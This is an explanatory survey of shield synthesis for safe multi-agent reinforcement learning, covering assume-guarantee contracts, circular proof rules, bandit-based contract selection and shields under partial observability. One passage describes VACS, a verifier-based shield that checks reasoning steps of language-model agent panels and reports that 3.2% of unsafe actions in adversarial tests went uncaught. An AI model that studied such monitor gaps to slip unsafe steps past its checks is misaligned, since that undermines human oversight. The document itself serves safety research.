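In return, splitting requires no guarantees from the designer and succeeds whenever a joint shield exists and the method's premise about available actions holds. The ordered method can fail even when a joint shield exists, whatever guarantees the designer tries, because some teams have no suitable order. For example, suppose two production units feed each other and neither can meet its demand without the other's supply. The unit that comes first in the order cannot rely on the other, so it cannot stay above 0.

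Adalat and colleagues call the ordered method the closest precedent to their own, but note that it requires an acyclic order and lacks an algorithm for finding the guarantees. Their contracts allow agents to rely on each other in a circle because a program certifies all the guarantees at once.

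## Local promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on each other in a circle by writing one promise for each agent and having a program check all the promises together. They call the set of promises a contract. The check requires solving a game over the full joint state space, so the method cannot handle teams as large as those of Brorholt and colleagues.

### Why a circle of promises usually proves nothing

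Suppose a pump cools a generator and the generator powers the pump. Each can run in the next second only if the other is running now. One engineer shows that the pump keeps running if the generator does, and another shows that the generator keeps running if the pump does. This does not prove that either machine ever runs, because both statements are also true if both machines are off. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes the same problem for two separately computed controllers, each of which must keep its guarantee only if the other keeps its own.

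The proof works if it follows the machines through time. If both are running at the start, each has what it needs to run in the next second, and so on for every second after that. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, turns this into a rule for two program components M₁ and M₂ with promises g₁ and g₂ and a requirement P:

M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁,
M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂, and
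g₁ and g₂ together imply P.

The first line means that for every k, a run of M₁ satisfies g₁ up to step k if it satisfied g₂ up to step k − 1. Each component relies only on what the other has already done. The rule would be unsound if ▷ meant a plain "if … then", as the idle machines show.

Circular rules can also make proofs smaller. In an ordered proof, the assumption about M₂ must cover everything M₂ could do, while in a circular proof it only has to cover what M₂ does when it runs with M₁. Abd Elkader wrote a program that finds the promises, and in every test they were smaller than the assumption an established ordered method found.

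A further problem with shields is that the safety of one agent's action can depend on what another agent does in the same step. In the earlier example, where two agents must not both choose 1, agent 1 can safely choose 1 only if agent 2 chooses 0 in that step. Agent 2's past actions don't determine this, so the promises have to restrict the current step, and the check has to cover every combination of actions the agents may take in it.

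### How a program certifies a contract

Each promise φᵢ is an LTL safety formula over a list of propositions assigned to agent i, such as "door 1 is open". As with any such requirement, the program translates every promise into an automaton, with states Qᵢ, and combines the automata with the environment's state space S into the contract product

X = S × Q₁ × … × Qₙ.

Each state of X records the environment's current state and the status of each promise. The method assumes a finite model that preserves every possible outcome of an action and the truth of every proposition.

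The program next searches for states in which the agents can keep all their promises forever while choosing independently. Call an action rectangle closed for a set W if every joint action in it leads only to states in W, whichever outcome the environment picks. The rounds are

W₀ = X,
Wₖ₊₁ = { x in X : no promise is broken in x, and some rectangle at x is closed for Wₖ }.

They end at a greatest fixed point W, the largest set that satisfies this condition with respect to itself. The contract is certified if it meets two conditions:

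1. The promises together imply the global requirement.
2. The initial state lies in W.

For every state in W, the program then picks one closed rectangle R₁ × … × Rₙ and gives agent i the set Rᵢ as its mask. If several rectangles are closed, it picks one with the most individual actions in total, breaking ties by the number of joint actions and then by a fixed order.

In the two-agent example, let agent 1 promise nothing and agent 2 promise always to choose 0. The environment's state has to include the last joint action so that agent 2's automaton can check it. The first condition holds because (1, 1) cannot occur if agent 2 always chooses 0. The first round removes every state in which agent 2 has chosen 1. In each remaining state, the rectangles {0} × {0}, {1} × {0} and {0, 1} × {0} are closed, so later rounds remove nothing. The program picks the largest rectangle, {0, 1} × {0}. Agent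 1 may then choose freely, so the team can play (1, 0). It could not do so if each agent's mask had to be safe against every action of its teammate. The team cannot play (0, 1), because agent 2 has promised not to choose 1.

The pump and the generator pass the same check if each promises to keep running. The first round eliminates every state except the one in which both run, and if both keep running, they stay in that state. A proof that takes the machines one at a time would fail, because neither machine's promise can be proved before the other's.

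### The soundness proof

Adalat and colleagues prove by induction over time that a certified contract keeps the system safe. By the second condition, the system starts in W. Suppose it is in W at step t. Every agent picks an action from its own mask, so the joint action lies in the chosen rectangle. This rectangle is closed for W, so the next state is also in W. No promise is broken in any state of W, so all the promises hold throughout the run, and by the first condition they imply the global requirement.

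The proof never uses one agent's promise to establish another's. The fixed-point computation checks all the promises in the same states, so the reasoning is not circular.

It also removes fewer states than the word "rectangle" suggests, because a single joint action counts as a rectangle, since each agent's mask may contain just one action. A state therefore has a closed rectangle exactly when at least one joint action keeps the team in W. A joint safety game in which no agent may break a promise uses the same test, so W is that game's winning region. The rectangles matter only afterwards, when the program turns the result into masks.

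Greedy splitting of a joint shield can produce the same masks, but a contract gives control over which rectangle the agents get. If both agents promise only that (1, 1) never occurs, {0, 1} × {0} and {0} × {0, 1} are both closed and equally large, and the program picks one without regard to reward. Agent 2's promise to choose 0 selects {0, 1} × {0}, which allows (1, 0).

### When the best safe policy survives

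Let π\* be a deterministic policy that earns the highest expected team reward of all safe policies. Adalat and colleagues prove that if at least one certified contract allows every action π\* takes in the states it reaches, the best policy under some certified contract earns exactly as much as π\*. Any policy that stays within certified masks is safe, so it cannot earn more than π\*. Since π\* itself stays within the masks of one contract, the best policy under that contract earns at least as much.

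Requiring masks to be independent never excludes π\* by itself, because π\* prescribes one joint action in each state, and a single joint action is a rectangle. In the finite, fully observable cooperative games that Adalat and colleagues consider, an optimal deterministic policy always exists. A contract that prescribes this policy's actions one by one would satisfy the theorem's condition, provided the propositions can tell the actions apart and the formulas are allowed to be long enough. But writing that contract requires already knowing the optimal policy. In practice, the theorem applies if the search happens to find a suitable contract, and the agents still have to learn π\* under it.

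### The search for contracts

The program forms candidate promises from each agent's propositions up to a fixed depth, combines them into contracts, and tests these one at a time. It tries promises of the form "always p" before promises about the next step, on the assumption that lasting commitments are more useful. It skips contracts that fail the first condition and solves the game for the rest. Contracts that pass both conditions go into a library. If the library is empty at the end, the program reports failure.

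The experiments limited formulas to a depth of two, counting a single proposition as depth one, and limited each agent to two active promises. Adalat and colleagues also disabled the "weak until" operator, which would have allowed promises such as "stay on the plate until the runner reaches the goal, or forever if it never does". The remaining promises were mostly that a proposition always holds or holds at the next step.

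Much of the skill therefore lies in choosing the propositions. For cars in a platoon, they include whether a car follows at a cautious distance and whether it drives smoothly for the car behind. For warehouse robots, one proposition is that the robot has made way for another that is carrying a requested shelf. Brorholt and colleagues had to write each guarantee by hand, whereas here a program builds the guarantees from propositions that a person still has to come up with.

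*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) avoids enumeration by computing a contract for two players directly from their game. It finds one whenever the players could both reach their goals by cooperating. Adalat and colleagues leave it to future work to find contracts with nearly the best reward without trying every candidate.

### Choosing a contract during training

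All contracts in the library are safe, but some allow more reward than others. Adalat and colleagues treat choosing a contract as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each contract is a machine, and the agents train under it for a block of 5 or 10 episodes. The program then records the block's score y, the average return per agent.

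Payoffs change during training because the agents keep learning, so old scores become misleading. After each block, the program multiplies the count N and the score total T of every contract by a discount η, then adds 1 to the count and y to the total of the contract it has just used. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

T/N + β √( log(1 + M) / N ),

where M is the sum of all the counts, or 1 if that sum is smaller. The first term is the contract's recent average score. The second is a bonus for contracts with little recent data, and β sets its weight.

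Suppose contract A has a count of 10 and an average of 5.0, and contract B has a count of 2 and an average of 4.5. With β = 1, the bonuses are 0.51 for A and 1.13 for B. B's total is 5.63 and A's is 5.51, so the program picks B. If B does poorly again, its average and bonus both fall, and the program picks A next.

With the discount of 0.95 used in the experiments, a score loses half its weight after about 14 blocks. The counts add up to at most 20, and late in training, a contract that the program tried once, 20 blocks ago, has a bonus of about 2.9. Rewards in the foraging test are normalized to at most 1, so with a bonus that large the program would keep returning to poor contracts. Adalat and colleagues therefore removed the bonus in that test by setting β to 0. After trying each contract once, the program always picks the one with the highest recent average.

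*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyzes this kind of discounted rule and compares it with a player who always knows the best machine of the moment. When payoffs can change, the expected total loss over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √T for any rule, whereas with fixed payoffs it can grow as slowly as log T. Adalat and colleagues do not claim that their selector converges to the best contract.

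They prove that the selection is safe as long as the program switches contracts only between episodes. Each episode then starts in the winning region of its contract and stays there. Switching during an episode could leave the system in a state that the new contract does not cover.

The agents also have to agree on which contract is active, so they need to communicate between blocks. Suppose one contract restricts agent 2 to action 0 and another restricts agent 1 to action 0. If agent 1 follows the first while agent 2 still follows the second, both may choose freely and can play (1, 1). After training, the contract stays fixed, so this risk disappears.

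### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning algorithms, with and without shields, in six cooperative environments. They ran every setting with three random seeds, for a million steps per run. The table shows the default requirement in each environment and how many contracts the program tested. The "stricter" column counts certified contracts that are stricter than the global requirement. The last column shows whether the agents can have separate masks, each safe against every action of the other agents.

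| Environment | Controlled agents | Requirement | Contracts tested | Certified | Stricter | Separate masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | keep all gaps between 0 and 20 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | yes |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | no train gets stuck | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | yes |
| Level-based foraging | 2 | no failed attempt to lift food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | yes |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | 2 | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | no |
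| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | make way for requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | no |
| Pressure plates | 3 | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |

Fewer than 0.2% of the platoon's candidates passed, compared with almost 10% in foraging. For the first four environments, the candidate count is one above the limit that Adalat and colleagues set for the search, so the program probably stopped before testing every candidate and may have missed better contracts.

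Very few certified contracts add anything to the global requirement. In the warehouse none does, so all 16 are equivalent to it. Equivalent contracts have the same safe joint actions, and because the rule for picking rectangles is fixed, they should also give the robots the same masks. The warehouse robots therefore benefit from the joint check, but the bandit algorithm has no meaningful choice between contracts.

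Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with separate masks in the settings where such masks exist. Their reward approached the upper reference, a single shielded controller that decides for all agents. With three runs per setting, the comparison is reliable only for large differences. It also omits greedy splitting, the more demanding baseline, which could have been tested even in the warehouse, where a joint shield existed.

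In the routing task, separate masks fail because an agent cannot push its teammate off the agent's reserved route. Only the teammate can keep that route clear, and its separate mask contains no promise to do so.

### Two holders and a runner

The pressure-plate environment shows most clearly how a promise can make safe behavior available. On a grid of 7 by 4 cells, a runner has to pass two doors to reach a goal. Door k is open only while holder k stands on plate k. Until the goal is reached, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered or passed:

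G( (¬Z ∧ (Iₖ ∨ Aₖ)) → Bₖ ) for both doors k.

Here Z means that the goal has been reached, Iₖ that the runner is in door k, Aₖ that it is beyond door k, and Bₖ that it can get back to the near side. To determine Bₖ, the program searches for a route, treating walls and closed doors as blocked and ignoring the other agents.

If a holder steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the door closes, which violates the requirement even though the runner did nothing wrong. Once the runner has gone through, no mask for it can prevent this. For agents with separate masks, Adalat and colleagues had to use a stricter rule that keeps the runner out of both doors and everything behind them. This keeps the agents safe, but the runner can never reach the goal.

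The certified contract has three promises. Each holder promises not to leave its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner promises to keep the return-route requirement. A holder may walk freely until it reaches its plate, after which its mask allows only actions that keep it there. The runner can enter an open door as long as the door's holder is committed, because the door will stay open behind it.

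This contract is not circular. Each holder can keep its promise by standing still, whatever the others do, and only the runner relies on anyone else. The ordered method could therefore have used the same promises, with the runner last. The promise in the two-agent example can also be kept whatever the other agent does. The warehouse example is a better argument for circular contracts, because each robot can block the other at one moment and need it to make way at the next, so neither can always come first in the order.

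The search contributed little here either. Adalat and colleagues limited it to a single profile, and the program tested only two contracts. The designers had already supplied the proposition "holder k has not abandoned plate k", which contains most of the solution.

### More safe behavior, but not larger teams

Every candidate that passes the first condition requires a separate fixed-point computation over S × Q₁ × … × Qₙ. For four robots on the 10 by 10 grid, one pass through the joint game takes about a minute, so 4,097 candidates would take about three days, even if the automata add no states. With ten robots, checking even one candidate is infeasible.

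The experiments are correspondingly small. The platoon has two controlled cars, speeds up to 2 and gaps up to 20, while Brorholt and colleagues computed local shields for nine controlled cars and gaps up to 200. Adalat and colleagues report that training takes no longer with contracts than with separate masks (0.73 hours versus 0.77 for one platoon run). But these times exclude building the library, which requires solving the joint games.

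Checking the agents one at a time would avoid the joint game, but Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, showed that a sound circular rule of this kind will fail to prove that some safe systems are safe. According to Abd Elkader, this result concerns rules that combine guarantees already known for the components. Rules that start from the requirement and look for suitable promises, like Abd Elkader's own, can be both sound and complete. However, they are for checking finished programs, and nobody has yet turned them into a method for computing shields.

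The guarantee also assumes that each agent can work out its own mask from the active contract and what it has observed so far, which neither certification condition covers. An agent's mask can depend on the whole product state, including where the other agents are and the status of their promises. A holder can work out its mask if it knows whether it is on its plate and whether the goal has been reached. A robot at a blind corner may not be able to if its mask depends on whether another robot is coming. The contract would still be certified, but the robot could not use its mask without receiving messages.

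When a team is small and a computer can solve its joint game, a contract can allow safe behavior that separate masks forbid, and it lets designers use reward to choose that behavior. Designers still need an order or separate regions when the joint game is too large to solve.

### Shields for agents that produce text

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies assume-guarantee shields to panels of AI agents that answer questions in mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Here, an action is a step of reasoning, which the system extracts from the agent's text as an operation, its arguments and a claim. Rules in a formal language state what must hold after a step if certain conditions held before it. For example, a step may not contradict an established fact. A program called the verifier checks each step against the agent's rules.

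If a step fails, the shield generates several alternatives and discards those that also fail. It then picks the remaining alternative that is closest in meaning to the original and best supported by facts. If none remain, the agent abstains. The shield does not solve a safety game or look ahead, so abstaining serves as the action that is always safe.

Each agent j has an assumption Aⱼ about the messages it receives and a guarantee Gⱼ about its own steps. The proof that the panel as a whole stays consistent has three parts:

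Aⱼ ⇒ Gⱼ for every agent j,
G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ, and
G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ the global consistency condition.

Read as plain implications, the first two would also be true if every agent broke its guarantee, as when the pump and the generator both stand still. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue by induction over rounds, which requires all agents to work in lock-step, and they exclude agents that send messages at different times.

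The guarantee is narrow. No agent executes a step that the verifier has found to violate that agent's rules, and a replacement step cannot introduce such a violation. If the three conditions hold, the panel's steps are also consistent with each other. The guarantee does not ensure that a correct step is among the alternatives or that the final answer is right, and it does not cover what happens inside the language models.

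It also depends on which rules an agent has. The system infers from past behavior how much weight each agent gives to five values, one of which is obeying the task's hard constraints. The shield enforces only the rules whose weight exceeds a threshold. Because the weights add up to 1, an agent can have at most two of the five rules at a threshold of 0.4, which gave the best accuracy in one test, and the rule about hard constraints may be left out.

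Zhang and colleagues tested panels of four agents instructed to favor different values. The table compares the full system, which uses shields and weights the agents' votes by their inferred values, with a shields-only version and a majority vote.

| Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Cybersecurity | Logical inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.5% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Shields only | 94.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 7.8% |
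| Full system | 95.0% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues removed the shields from the full system in the mathematics test, accuracy stayed at 95.0%, but the rate of inconsistencies in the reasoning rose from 0 to 14.7%. They call the system a proof of concept that is not ready for operational use. In adversarial tests, it rejected or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of cases. The guarantee covers only violations that the verifier detects, so the remaining 3.2% do not contradict it.

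## Shields for agents that see only part of the state

A robot with a noisy or short-range sensor often cannot tell which state it is in. Its shield must track every state the robot might be in and forbid any action that would be unsafe in even one of them. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so partial observation can make an otherwise easy game infeasible to solve.

### The set of possible states

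The usual model here is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The set B of possible states starts out as the set of initial states. After an action a and an observation z, the shield replaces it with

B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and z can occur in s′ }.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this update requires only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities. As with full observation, the shield remains safe if the list contains extra transitions.

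Suppose the car in the car-and-wall game can read its speed but not its distance. It stands still at distance 3 or 4, then accelerates, holds its speed and brakes.

| Last action | Possible states (d, v) | Safe in the nearer state | Safe in the farther state | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 0), (4, 0) | all three | all three | all three |
| accelerate | (2, 1), (3, 1) | brake, hold | brake, hold | brake, hold |
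| hold | (1, 1), (2, 1) | brake | brake, hold | brake |
| brake | (1, 0), (2, 0) | brake, hold | all three | brake, hold |

In the third row, holding speed is safe at distance 2 but crashes the car at distance 1, so the shield forbids it. A car that started at distance 4 must therefore stop at distance 2 and can never park at the wall. If a sensor lit up at distance 1, the shield could remove (1, 1) from the set when the sensor stayed dark, and the car could hold its speed.

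Remembering the set already helps a great deal. A shield based only on the current speed, like a local game projected onto the observed variables, could never let this car start moving, because a stationary car might be at distance 1.

In this game, braking is safe in every winning state, so the possible states always share a safe action. Other systems lack such an action. Suppose a robot is in one of two cells that look the same, and the only safe move is left in one and right in the other. Each cell is winning if the robot knows which one it is in, but the pair is losing because no move is safe in both. The shield must therefore also forbid earlier actions that could leave the robot unsure which cell it is in, even if each cell they lead to is winning on its own. Intersecting the safe actions of the possible states doesn't rule out those earlier actions, so the program has to solve a game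 whose states are sets of possible states.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that the agent can win the original game exactly when it can win this game over sets. An agent that can win from a set can also win from any subset of it, because it then knows more, so their algorithm reduces the work by storing only the largest winning sets.

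Observations also rule out many sets. The car's 12 states form 4,095 non-empty sets, but all the states have the same speed in only 45 of them. A track with 100 distances still has about 10³⁰ sets for each speed. Many of these sets may never occur, but if the agent must also reach a goal, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

Carr and colleagues used a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that searches for a winning region with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints. The method finds a large winning region, but not necessarily the largest, so the shield may forbid safe actions.

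### Dividing the model into submodels

Dividing 40 states into four groups of 10 gives each group at most 1,023 non-empty sets of states, compared with about a trillion for the whole model. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use this kind of division to compute shields for single agents. Their example is a grid divided into quadrants. Each submodel contains its core states and every outside state the agent can reach from them in one step. These border states are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. The neighboring submodel covers what happens after the agent crosses.

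The submodels exchange little information during synthesis, so a program can compute their shields in parallel. Each submodel's starting states include those where the agent may enter from a neighbor. If a submodel has no goal, its goal becomes reaching the border states that lead toward a submodel that has one. While the agent runs, all the shields receive the same history of actions and observations. The program gives each shield the possible states in its submodel and intersects the actions that the shields allow. For example, if the agent might be in the top-left or the top-right quadrant, it can take only actions that both quadrants' shields allow.

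Each submodel contains a core set of states and all the states one step away from them. Its shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of allowed actions reaches an unsafe state, provided that every state of the model lies in some core and every initial state is a starting state of its submodel.

The theorem does not guarantee that an allowed action always exists. Suppose one submodel of the car-and-wall game covers distances 3 and 4, another covers 1 and 2, and the car sees the full state. From (3, 1), the car can accelerate into (1, 2), which is a border state of the far submodel. The far shield allows this move because the border state is absorbing and is not a crash, so the shield treats it as safe forever. The near shield then has no action to allow, because all three actions crash the car. The theorem still holds because it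 covers only allowed actions, but the moving car has to take one of the three.

The shields can also leave the agent with no allowed action when its possible states lie on both sides of a border. If the two cells in the left-or-right example are in different quadrants, one shield allows only left and the other only right. Neither submodel contains this conflict, so solving them separately cannot reveal it. Safety at the borders is therefore proved only for the next step, and safety after that depends on the assumption that the shields still have an action in common after the crossing.

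Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) close the first of these gaps in an earlier paper, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. They divide a grid into rooms and start with the room that contains the goal. Their method allows an exit from a neighboring room only if it leads into the winning region already computed for the next room. The program updates the rooms until nothing changes. They prove that the agent can then always continue toward the goal. The proof requires the whole set of exit cells the agent might be in to be winning in the next room, not just each cell separately.

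This stricter rule excludes some winning states. In one of the paper's examples, a robot stands just inside a room, and both ways onward could lead it into an obstacle. It could safely go back to the previous room and enter again from a better position. But the two rooms' winning regions depend on each other, so the algorithm never adds the state.

Sheng and colleagues computed shields for all nine of their test models, the largest with 1.2 million states. Computing a single shield for the whole model took longer than the one-hour limit on three. None of the shielded robots entered an unsafe state. However, their planner represents the set of possible states with random samples, so it could miss an unsafe state if it drew too few samples.

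### How much larger the models became

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments "two orders of magnitude" larger than earlier methods could, but the gain is smaller in the state counts they report. They tested the method in four grid domains: avoiding traps, managing fuel, evading a faster robot and intercepting one.

| Domain | Largest model with a single shield | Largest model with combined shields | Ratio |
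|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states | 401 states | 1.6 |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 4,609 | 3.8 |
| Evade | 10,368 | 16,391 | 1.6 |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 49,235 | 5.1 |

The combined method also solved Evade on a 16 by 16 grid, for which the comparison lists no total. That grid has 16 times as many pairs of positions as the largest one solved with a single shield, so even this increase is probably well below a factor of 100. The number of sets may have grown much more, but the comparison does not include it. On the largest models that both methods solved, combining shields cut computing time by a factor of four to seven.

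Agents with either kind of shield committed no violations, while unshielded agents averaged 3,153 during training. Carr and colleagues do not count forbidden actions. The closest measure is the share of successful runs, which during training was 75% with combined shields and 90% with a single one, and after training was 95% with either. In the two domains with a second robot, that robot is part of the environment, so the only assumption about its behavior is that it moves as modeled.

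### Why different observations can make synthesis undecidable

A shield for a single agent only has to track the set of possible states. This is not enough when several agents see different things, because whether agent 1's action is safe depends on what agent 2 does, which depends on what agent 2 has observed. Agent 1 may therefore have to consider what agent 2 believes, including what agent 2 believes about agent 1.

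Melcer and colleagues point out that finding local shields is a form of decentralized controller synthesis, which is undecidable in general when the controllers receive different observations. This means that no algorithm can determine for every system whether suitable controllers exist. It also means that no computable limit on the controllers' memory suffices for every system, because a program could then decide whether suitable controllers exist by trying all those within the limit.

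A practical method will therefore sometimes fail to find a shield even when one exists. The greedy method for splitting joint shields avoids the difficulty by assuming that all agents make the same safety-relevant observation. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues dropped this assumption but limited how much each agent remembers.

### Finding local shields that fit every observation

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) models the team's environment as a decentralized partially observable environment automaton. The automaton consists of the agents, the states, the possible initial states, each agent's actions and observations, and the set of states that each joint action can lead to, without rewards or probabilities.

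The method first computes a joint shield as if the agents could see the whole state. For each state, it lists every maximal action rectangle that this shield allows. It must then choose one rectangle per state. When agent i observes o, it may take an action only if that action is in its part of the chosen rectangle for every state where it could observe o.

A poor choice of which actions to allow one agent can leave another with no safe action. In an example by Melcer and colleagues, two agents must choose the same action, 0 or 1, in one state and different actions in another. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. If the method has agent 1 always play 0, agent 2 would have to play 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, which it cannot do without knowing the state. If agent 2 always plays 0 instead, agent 1 can play 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

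Trying every combination would take too long, so the method uses a SAT solver. One group of variables records which rectangle the solver chooses in each state, and another records which actions each agent may take after each observation. The constraints are:

1. Every state has a chosen rectangle.
2. If the chosen rectangle leaves out an agent's action, the agent may not take that action after any observation it could make in that state.
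3. Every agent has at least one allowed action after every observation.

Any solution is a decentralized shield. If none exists, the designer can let the agents remember one or more earlier observations. The particles that see only positions needed just one earlier observation. But more memory makes the problem much larger. On the grid maps, one step of history increased the number of variables from 582,084 to 13.4 million and the splitting time from under a second to about a minute, not counting the time to compute the joint shield.

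A shield may exist even when the solver fails to find one. The solver might succeed with a longer history. It also fails if the joint shield lets the team into a state where only fully informed agents could stay safe, although local shields that keep the team out of that state might work.

As with greedy splitting, each agent must assume that its teammates obey their own shields. It does not need to know what they have observed, because the solver has already accounted for every observation they could make.

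### What limited sight cost in reward

Melcer and colleagues measured permissiveness only through the reward trained agents earned. In their hardest test, two robots on a 6 by 6 grid can see only adjacent cells and must move at every step. A flashlight extends a robot's view to five cells for one step and then has to recharge. Only the SAT-based method found local shields in this test. The table gives average discounted rewards over ten runs with random starting positions.

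| Recharge time (steps) | Local, no history | Local, one step | Local, two steps | Joint shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

Unshielded robots committed between 5 and 7 violations per 100 episodes, while shielded ones committed none. At the longest recharge time, robots with memoryless local shields scored about 100 points lower than robots with the joint shield, and adding two steps of history reduced the gap to 14. For a short time after a flash, memory lets a robot narrow down where the other one can be, so its shield can allow more moves. The joint shield uses the full state, so the gap includes the effects of both limited sight and acting independently.

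As in the earlier particle test, agents with the joint shield did not always earn more reward than agents with local shields, although the joint shield allows more actions. On a 10 by 10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, robots with local shields and one step of history earned 57.2, compared with 16.9 for robots with the joint shield, whose results varied widely between runs.

### Local shields written as a process

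Yang and Yoshida (April 2026) let the designer supply part of the coordination by writing a short program, called a shield process. The program specifies which set the next state must lie in and what the process does afterwards. The process can repeat itself or branch according to the current state.

A compiler turns the process into a global machine that tracks the set of possible states and the current position in the process. For each situation, this machine selects the largest action rectangle that keeps to the process. The compiler then derives a local machine for each agent, which tracks all the states the global machine might be in, given what the agent has observed. The agent may take the actions allowed in all of these states. Since the global machine tracks sets of states, each local machine tracks sets of sets. For a model with 10 states, the global machine can have over 1,000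 states, and a local machine can have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Far fewer may occur in practice, but the method was tested only on grids with at most 25 cells.

An example with two blind agents shows why memory matters. Both receive the same observation at every step, so no shield based on the current observation alone can work. The designer writes a process that prescribes the state after each of three steps. By counting steps, each agent knows which move is due, and both reach their targets without colliding. Each agent must assume that the other started at the same time, runs the same process and obeys its own shield.

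Yang and Yoshida compared two general processes. P₁ requires only that the next state always be safe, and it often forces agents to stay where they are. P₂ has a separate branch for every combination of observations the agents could make, so the machine can choose a different rectangle for each. The table shows how often all the agents reached their targets when they chose at random among their allowed actions. A shield fails when it has no action to allow.

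| Grid | Agents | View radius | Reached, no shield | Reached, P₁ | Reached, P₂ | P₂ fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 1 | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 0 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

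Agents with either shield never collided, while unshielded agents collided in 73% to 99% of runs. P₁ never failed, but it was so conservative that the agents rarely reached their destinations. P₂ was far less conservative, but with three agents and a view radius of 1 it failed in more than a third of runs. When a shield fails, its agent has no action known to be safe, so P₂ does not guarantee safety in these settings.

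Yang and Yoshida give no general soundness theorem. They instead use PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find the highest and lowest chance of a collision or a shield failure across all policies. For the blind agents, these probabilities were all zero. The check is necessary because a local machine ignores branches in which the process has already failed if another branch is still possible. If a failed branch is the real one, the machine could allow an unsafe action.

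The difference between P₁ and P₂ persisted after training on a 3 by 3 grid with two agents. Agents that trained with P₁ did only slightly better than random agents under the same shield. Agents that trained with P₂ or received it after training did best. Yang and Yoshida do not compare either process with a joint shield, so it is unknown how many safe joint actions P₂ still forbids.
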